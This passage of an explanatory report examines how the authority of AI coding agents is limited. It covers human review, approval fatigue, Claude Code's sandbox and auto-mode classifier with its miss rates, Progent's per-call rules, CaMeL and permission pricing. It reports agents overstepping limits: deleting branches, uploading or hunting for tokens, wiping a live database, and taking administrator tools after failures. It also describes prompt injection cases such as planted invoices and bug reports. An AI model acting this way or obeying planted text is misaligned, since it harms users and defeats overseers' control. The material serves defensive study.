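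Merging the excess changes unread triples output, but it increases serious faults even more. Suppose one pull request in 50 has a serious fault and careful review catches four out of five of these. The old team merged 0.4 serious faults a week. The new team merges 0.8 from the changes it reads and 2 from those it doesn't. The total is 2.8 a week, seven times the old team's figure.

The company He and colleagues studied ended up close to this example. Its pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were about 310 pull requests for each of those 100, and about 99 of them had no human review. Late in the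 period, the company also began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes instead of waiting for a person.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Silent approval can be reasonable, since a correct two-line fix needs no comment. But pull requests were also getting larger, so reviewers probably weren't reading everything as closely as they used to.

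The doubled output therefore partly reflects a weaker check. On these figures, pull requests per developer with at least one human review rose about 1.6-fold, but those with a human reviewer's comment rose only about 12%. Close review didn't get faster either. Before the surge, nine in ten merged changes that received comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. The time needed for nine in ten to finish peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

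Open-source projects have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared changes written by people alone with changes that people wrote with AI, and reports that 79% of the merged human-and-AI pull requests had no review or comment from anyone but their author. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes accepted faster than core members did, although they presumably knew the code less well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that across 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other changes. Some of that decline may be harmless if automated checks now catch what reviewers used to point out.

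Agents' pull requests may look easier to review than they are. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, possibly because people give agents narrower tasks. A study by He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month and found that the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

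### What a merge approval guarantees

GitHub can require a person to click before an agent's changes are merged, but it can't make that person read them. If the person always accepts the changes unread, the agent can in practice change the live product after a short delay. Approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention after many approval requests, can therefore remove the limit on the agent without anyone changing a setting.

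Passing automated tests does not mean a change is ready to merge. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide what their projects accept, to judge 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers would not have merged many of those that passed the tests. Maintainers may object that a change breaks other code or is badly written, even when it passes the tests for its own task. Human judgment was also inconsistent, as the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

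An AI reviewer can read every change, and it will catch some faults that a hurried person would miss. But GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot's reviewer may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and tells users to add careful human review. If an AI reviewer's approval replaces a person's, what the agent can change again depends on a model's judgment, though a different model's. Text planted in the code might mislead both models. Limiting which files the reviewer can approve helps, because ordinary software enforces that limit. A company could let it approve changes to documentation but require a person to approve changes to the code that handles payments.

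A bad merge is easy to revert because the repository keeps every earlier version of the code, but a revert doesn't undo what the code did while it was running. If a merged change makes a shop pay each refund twice, a revert stops further double payments, but the shop still has to recover the money it has already sent. If the change sends customers' addresses and a password to an outside server, reverting it an hour later doesn't bring the addresses back, and the stolen password keeps working until someone replaces it.

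For the same reason, the steady revert rate at the company that He and colleagues studied is only weak evidence that its changes were safe. The rate counts each revert once, whether the faulty code misplaced a button or leaked a database, and it leaves out unnoticed faulty code. The study had no data on incidents, and He and colleagues read the merge and revert rates only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

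## Claude Code: approval prompts, a sandbox and an automatic check

GitHub's agent works on a temporary cloud machine, where its code stays until a person reviews it. Claude Code more often runs on the developer's own computer, with the developer's access to files and accounts. A command that deletes a folder or sends a request to a live server takes effect immediately, and rejecting the pull request later doesn't undo it. Anthropic has limited these commands in three ways. At first, users approved each one. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox, in which the operating system blocks access to files or networks outside a set list. In March 2026, it introduced auto mode, in which a second model checks actions before they run.

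### Approving each action

In its original mode, Claude Code could read files but had to ask the user to allow or refuse each file edit and most commands. Users were accepting 93% of these prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since an agent that proposed only sensible commands would deserve 100% approval. Anthropic therefore compares permission requests with the plans that Claude Code can present before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Part of that gap must arise because users normally steer the work by sending back a plan, while they have little reason to dispute a command that runs the tests.

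*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that fatigue is at least part of the explanation, arguing that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. A reviewer who gets several hundred requests has more chances to stop a dangerous command than one who gets five, but is likely to approve the three-hundredth routine request without reading it.

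Even an alert user may be unable to tell what a command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For instance, a prompt might show "python3 setup.py" without showing what the script will do.

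Many users gradually turn off the prompts by writing allow-rules, settings that let every command of a certain form run without asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost everything a shell command can. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some time switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

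*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a silent widening of what the user trusts. Each click saves a small interruption, and the user never explicitly decides to give the agent nearly unrestricted power. But experienced users, who approve automatically more often, also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They seem to have switched from checking each command beforehand to watching the work as it happens. This works for a mistake that unfolds over several minutes, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

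### A sandbox around the commands

With the sandbox, the user decides once which folders and network addresses commands may reach, and commands then run within those limits without prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two limits. File isolation lets a command change files only in the current project's folder. Network isolation sends all of a command's traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests only to approved addresses. The list of approved addresses starts empty, and Claude Code asks the user when a command needs an address that isn't on it. Both limits also apply to any program a command starts, so the setup script in the earlier example would run under them whatever it contained.

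File isolation and network isolation depend on each other. If an agent follows an instruction planted in a web page, file isolation alone wouldn't stop it from reading a private key and sending it to a stranger. With network isolation alone, the agent could still alter files that programs outside the sandbox rely on, and those programs have network access.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts would mostly concern steps outside the agreed limits, which makes them more worth reading. But the figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, and it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

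The sandbox gets in the way of some ordinary work. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists these problems:

- Docker, which packages programs to run in isolated containers, doesn't work inside it.
- Jest, a common tool for running tests, hangs unless the user turns off a helper program.
- On a Mac, the command-line tools for GitHub, Google Cloud and Terraform (which sets up and removes cloud servers) may fail to make secure connections.
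- Windows users have to run the sandbox inside a Linux layer.

If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code can retry it outside the sandbox, but only with the user's approval, and a company can forbid such retries. Users can also permanently exempt a tool from the sandbox. Anthropic suggests this for Docker and for the Mac tools that can't connect. Those include Terraform and the cloud tools, which are among the programs best able to destroy a live system, so the exemptions can remove the limit where it matters most. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting in that case.

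The default limits wouldn't necessarily have prevented the PocketOS deletion either. Commands in the sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks those locations, so a sandboxed agent could still have found the token. It would then have needed access to Railway's address, which a developer with a staging environment on Railway might well have approved already. That approval would have let through requests to delete the live volume as well as requests to update staging.

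The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and connected MCP servers run outside the sandbox. To isolate everything, a user can run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort for these as medium to high, compared with minimal or low for the built-in sandbox. Anthropic also runs Claude Code on its own cloud machines, in an arrangement much like GitHub's. The user's GitHub token stays outside the machine, the agent gets a scoped credential, and a proxy checks, among other things, that the agent pushes only to its assigned branch.

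### A second model that judges each action

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Simon Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) for people who had switched off the approval prompts and didn't want to maintain a sandbox. Anthropic had been keeping a log of incidents in which its own agents were "overeager", meaning that they were trying to help but took a step the user wouldn't have approved. One agent deleted branches from a shared repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

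One example from the log closely resembles the start of the PocketOS case. An agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode is designed to block this search because the tokens may belong to other tasks.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules. Claude Code sets aside the very broad rules while auto mode is on.
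2. Edits to files in the project folder also run at once, because the developer can review and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the computer, goes to a classifier, the second model that decides whether to allow or block it.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single word, under instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier processes the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second result determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

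Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. The agent therefore can't justify a bad action to the classifier by claiming that the user implicitly agreed, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate scan looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads and warns the agent about them. But without the tool results, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

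When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way. This keeps a wrong block from ending the session, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that searching for another route can itself feel like overreach if the user objected to the aim rather than the method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions. In an unattended run, there may be no one to approve them. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at either limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

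### How often the check is wrong

In March, Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for the full check, on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
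| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes most of the wrong blocks but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. In a session with 200 checked calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, which is close to the limit of 20 and more than most people would tolerate.

Even 0.4% adds up over a long session. If a session has 200 checked calls and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a wrong block, the chance of at least one is

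1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%, with an average of 0.8 wrong blocks per session. Real errors are probably not independent. A company whose internal servers the classifier doesn't recognise may get several wrong blocks in one afternoon, while another company gets none in a month. Clustering leaves the average the same but means that fewer sessions have any wrong block. The payroll software company Gusto reported that about 10% of its sessions included a block, right or wrong. At a steady 0.4%, it would take only about 26 checked calls to reach 10%, so its typical session may simply be short.

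A wrong block usually leads to one retry, whereas a missed action can destroy a database. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about 9 misses among 52 actions. If the 52 actions were a random sample, a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. But Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

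In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user says "clean up the PR" and the agent overwrites the branch's shared history, which is related to the request but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It called auto mode a big improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

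In the first outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the miss rate reached 81%, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted extent of the action wasn't. The result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the prompts concentrated on the kind of case that is hardest for the classifier. It does suggest that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly people state what they want.

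### Comparing the check with people

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic wanted to know whether it did better than an ordinary user responding to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

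The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110. Using the two together would have raised the share blocked only from 89% to 89.6%, so on these figures a tired person adds almost nothing to the automatic check.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in Claude Code so far. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who get through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. It also can't be the main reason the testers did badly, since they blocked only 17% even early on.

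The participants may have had less reason to care because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. A sensible person might approve a command in a throwaway folder that they would refuse at work. The participants also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The study shows that auto mode beat this group by a very wide margin, but not how often a developer blocks a dangerous command aimed at their own live database.

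People did much better in an independent experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved every action blocked 59.6% of these. When a model handled the harmless-looking actions and passed the rest to a person, 53.9% were blocked. The session took about 11 minutes, every prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had little time to tire and plenty of reminders to look closely. The overreach was also milder than a destructive command. For example, most participants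 let the assistant phone the airport unasked.

A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but it gives little support to the idea that writing their own rules helps people protect themselves better.

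Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions only. For example, 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions might each include six with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

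The productivity claim has the same problem. Users of auto mode on Anthropic's business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Removing interruptions very likely helps, but Anthropic didn't assign the mode at random, and early adopters may already have been giving agents the most work.

Two outside companies, both working with Anthropic, tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But with all checks off, the average success rate against those models was only 0.09%, so nearly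 all of the resistance came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode. Willison, who has long warned about this kind of attack, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

All of these August figures come from the company that sells the product, and auto mode makes it more useful for long tasks. The gap in the tester study is too wide for a modest bias to explain, but the figures from real use are less reliable.

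### From coding to other work

Auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Business customers on the remaining plans could choose when to adopt it, but interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Few people change a default, so most Claude Code users will probably supervise their agents this way.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most other Claude apps on its individual and team plans. It noted that its published data covers only Claude Code. That matters because coding has safeguards that other work lacks. Auto mode does not check edits in a project folder, on the grounds that a developer can review and undo them. An email or a payment has no version history, so safety depends more on the classifier. The new users may also be more like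 Yan's participants than like professional testers, which makes the 13.6% figure a doubtful guide to what they lose when the prompts disappear.

### A fixed boundary and a judgment that is usually right

A sandbox and auto mode both replace the prompt, but a correctly set sandbox blocks every forbidden write, while auto mode relies on a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. Anthropic makes the same distinction, calling the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". If the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such actions gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%.

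Auto mode is a borderline case of limited authority because another language model, by default one from the same family, enforces the limit. The two models might miss the same problems, though withholding the agent's explanations from the checking model makes it harder for the agent's errors to carry over.

An automatic check that judges actions can also catch problems that a sandbox's boundary can't define. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the request. A sandbox that allowed connections to the cloud provider would have let it through, because the read-only and administrative roles come from the same address. Users can run auto mode and a sandbox together, and Anthropic recommends adding an isolation boundary for unattended work. For high-stakes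 changes to live systems, it still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

In auto mode, a user can forbid an action either in the conversation or with a deny rule. If the user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier treats it as a reason to block any push. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation at each check, and the message may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was also an instruction given in conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier and in every mode.

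## Rules on each tool call and what they cost in completed tasks

A deny rule in Claude Code blocks one kind of action and leaves everything else to other checks. A least-privilege system instead blocks every tool call except the ones the current task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this by sitting between an agent and its tools and checking each call against a list of rules before it runs.

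### A rule for one invoice

Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $480 to a printing firm, Harlow Print, whose account number is 0193. In simplified form, the rule could be:

    allow send_money
    when account == "0193" and amount == 480
    otherwise return "Only the $480 payment to Harlow Print is allowed"

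If the agent follows an instruction planted in an email and tries to send the money to another account, or to send Harlow $4,800, the arguments don't meet the conditions and Progent blocks the call. Conditions can also use ranges, lists of permitted values and text patterns, such as one that matches any email address at the user's company. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

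After refusing a tool call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message. In their tests, Shi and colleagues used the error message, which gives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the user's task some other way.

The Harlow rule doesn't stop the agent from paying the invoice twice, because Progent checks each call separately and doesn't count them. Both payments have the right account and amount, so both go through. Progent could tighten the rules after the first payment, but it looks for changes mainly after calls that bring in new information, and a payment brings in very little. Stopping the second payment would require a counter in the payment system. Surapani and colleagues found that limits on combined effects, such as this one, are missing across the field.

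### Who writes the rules and who changes them

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent reads anything from outside. A company can add permanent rules, which Progent applies first and which the drafted rules can't override. For example, the company could forbid payments to any account that isn't on its list of suppliers.

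The first draft of the rules is often too narrow. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules can be narrowed to allow messages only to that name. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

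The legitimate request and the malicious one both arrive in text that the agent reads, and the model that updates the rules might fall for either. Progent therefore checks its proposals with ordinary logic. Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that a list of rules P allows. Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old rules already allowed every call the new ones allow. A solver, a program that proves or disproves logical statements, checks this for all possible arguments. Every other change needs approval, including one that gives up one permission in exchange for another. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink until someone approves an addition. In the tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, so an approver would see far fewer requests than a Claude Code user does in manual mode.

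### What the rules prevented

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office software. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that each attack trial pairs a user's task with one the attacker wants done. The agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated accounts then determine whether the attack counts as successful.

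The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, both acted as the agent and wrote the rules.

| Rules | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| First draft only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated, with every addition approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updated, with a careful person reviewing the first draft and every addition | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first draft of the rules. The solver's guarantee did not contribute to the headline figure of 1.0%, because Progent approved every addition in that setting. The protection came from a model that mostly drafted sensible rules, so another model or a harder attack could produce a different figure. Attacks written to trick the updating model raised the success rate only marginally.

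The 0% setting assumes a reviewer who never allows payments to unrestricted recipients and spots any malicious address. The testers in Anthropic's study were far less reliable, approving most of the dangerous commands they saw.

On a second benchmark, ASB, the rules cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

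They report that GPT-4o completed about as many tasks with the rules as without them. Some other models completed slightly fewer when nobody was attacking. Under attack, agents completed more tasks with the rules, probably because planted text diverted them less often. An older defence, which picks a set of tools before the task starts, reduced task completion more than the rules did and stopped fewer attacks. It can only keep or remove a whole tool, so allowing a payment to Harlow would also allow payments to any other account.

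The benefit is smaller for models that already resist planted instructions. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without rules and 0.5% with them. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which used 24 AgentDojo tasks, planted text reached a GPT model in 141 of 144 sessions, and the model never tried to carry it out. The rules had nothing to prevent there, but in sessions without planted text, two rule-based systems still lowered the model's rate of completed tasks by 13 and 8 percentage points. These estimates are rough because there were so few tasks, and the 95% intervals run from a loss of more than 20 points to no loss.

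That result is for fixed attack texts, and an attacker who adapts to the model may do better. AgentDojo also measures only attacks, so none of these percentages include the value of stopping an agent's own mistakes. A rule on the deletion command would have been just as useful at PocketOS, where no attacker was involved.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is stricter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the design. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls, while a separate part of the system handles text from outside.

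If the user asks CaMeL to pay the invoice in their inbox, the program might find the invoice, extract the account and amount, and make the payment. Planted text in the invoice can't add a step, because the program already exists when CaMeL reads the invoice, but it can change a value such as the account number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy at every tool call. The policy might block payments to an account whose number came from an email.

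That policy stops the fraud, but it also blocks payment of legitimate invoices. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) measured the loss on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%) with each of the two models tested. Randori, a rival system from the same paper, succeeded about twice as often, and so did CaMeL with its policies off. The policies, rather than the fixed plan, therefore seem to have cut CaMeL's completed tasks by about half. On the Slack tasks, CaMeL completed 7 of 21, and a similar system called TypeGuard completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on.

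Many of the lost tasks require the agent to read something and then act on what it contains. In three of the banking tasks, it must open a file and take a sensitive action based on the contents. Randori can complete these only if it is allowed to declare the contents trustworthy, and a forged file could then change the action. Any policy must either block such tasks or accept this risk, because the user has asked for untrusted text to determine what happens.

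The fixed plan also reduces the number of tasks completed when the work is less predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) sets tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life that force an agent to change its plan as it learns more. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that some of these tasks depend on helpful instructions from third parties. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the *AgentDyn* tasks with any model. Missing policies may partly explain this result, since *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own trials, saying that each set of tools needs extensive policies written for it.

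Progent lets the agent replan, which probably helps it complete more tasks. But Progent doesn't track where a value came from, so a rule that allows payments to any account will also allow a payment to a forged account number.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

Progent and CaMeL restrict an agent from outside, regardless of which tool it would choose. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examines which tools agents choose, using the 544-scenario test that Parkinson and colleagues cite.

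Each scenario offers six simulated tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones, and any of them can finish the task alone. The ordinary tools return a temporary error on first use, such as a lost connection, and work on the second try. An agent fails the scenario if it uses a tool with broader permissions before trying all three ordinary ones. In one case, the small model Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool was briefly unreachable, so the model switched to an administrator's tool that skipped the enrolment checks.

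Six of the 11 agents used an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Failed calls made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. The standard is strict, since many human administrators would also use the stronger tool after two failures. Still, connection errors are common in real work, and an attacker might be able to cause them.

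Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to stop agents from choosing tools with more privileges than they need. Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. In one model, it cut the harmfulness score from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the rate of over-privileged choices only fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a second model, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An agent can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning that it shouldn't use an administrator's tool to enrol a student.

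Prompting agents to prefer the least powerful tool, and to retry at the same level before moving up, helped somewhat, but the effect weakened once the ordinary tools began to fail. Training for the specific behaviour worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models good examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score for each attempt. A model gained 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools and lost 1 point for using a powerful tool too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its results on general knowledge, mathematics and tool-use tests hardly changed.

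The ordinary tools in training failed once and then worked, as they did in the test, so the model may partly have learned to retry rather than to avoid excess privilege. Even if the whole gain carried over to real tools, an agent that takes excess power in 27% of such cases still needs an enforced limit. The training would mainly help by making the agent run into that limit less often.

### Putting a price on permissions

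An agent can't compare two plans using only an instruction to prefer less power. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which gives each permission a price that the agent can see while it plans. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually, and the agent can return a permission early to use less of the budget. When the budget runs out, the system that issues credentials withdraws all borrowed permissions.

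The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h·w

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight w depends on what the permission allows, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send or change things outside, all in one session. With one of these three s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

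Suppose an agent has been reading public bug reports, which count as untrusted text, and now has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, because writing to a public repository adds an outside channel and doubles the multiplier. If the agent reads for six minutes, borrows write access for six more and then returns both permissions, it uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the repeated request. Borrowing read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

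Parkinson and colleagues also simulate the attack in which a planted bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories but doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. It can't publish anything, because the session already combines untrusted text with sensitive data. The owner receives a single request covering 22 more private repositories, from an agent that was supposed to be summarising bug reports. This is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

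These numbers come from a simulation with illustrative values. It is not yet known whether real models would respond to the prices, and there is some reason for doubt because instructions became less effective in Yang and colleagues' test. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing four groups of agents: one with no signal, one with an instruction, one that sees prices, and one that sees prices and also has an enforced budget. If only the enforced budget helps, the visible prices add little.

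The budget and the forbidden combinations still apply if the agent ignores the prices, as long as every credential it can reach comes through the same system. The token that PocketOS's agent found in a file would not have come through it. The budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but this may not stop a leak, which takes seconds. The rule on combinations also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read both public bug reports and private code can't move that code into a public project without a special exception, even if its owner wants it to.

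### Requests that leave the details open

The Harlow rule was easy to write because the user gave the account and the amount. People more often say "pay the invoice Harlow sent", which leaves those details in the invoice. *AutoDojo* classifies 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified. Another 30 leave some argument open, and 12 leave open what the agent should do. AgentDyn's designers wanted open-ended tasks, so ordinary requests may be more precise.

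When a request to pay an invoice is vague, a model drafting the rules can either block payment until the agent has read the invoice, in which case the payment needs approval, or allow payment to any account. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent may grant too much permission when the request is ambiguous.

The second choice also lets an attacker exploit the solver's check. Suppose the rules allow payments to any account and the agent reads a forged invoice. The updating model may then propose to allow payments only to the account on that invoice, which belongs to the attacker. Progent applies this rule automatically because it is narrower than the old one. A permanent rule limiting payments to known suppliers would stop the fraud, but it would add a step whenever the company takes on a new supplier.

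Some requests require the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation instructions and follow them. The agent finds a fake project page whose commands install malicious software. A rule against running commands from web pages would stop the attack, but it would also block the task the user requested.

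### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents have no named tools for payments or email. They read screenshots and send clicks and keystrokes. A rule on such an agent's calls could only refer to something like "click at position 640, 410", and that position might hold a Pay button on one page and a Cancel button on the next. Christodorescu and colleagues call it nonsensical to write security rules at this level. Progent doesn't cover these agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that future rules could confine clicks to a permitted application's part of the screen, but that wouldn't distinguish a $480 payment from a $4,800 one.

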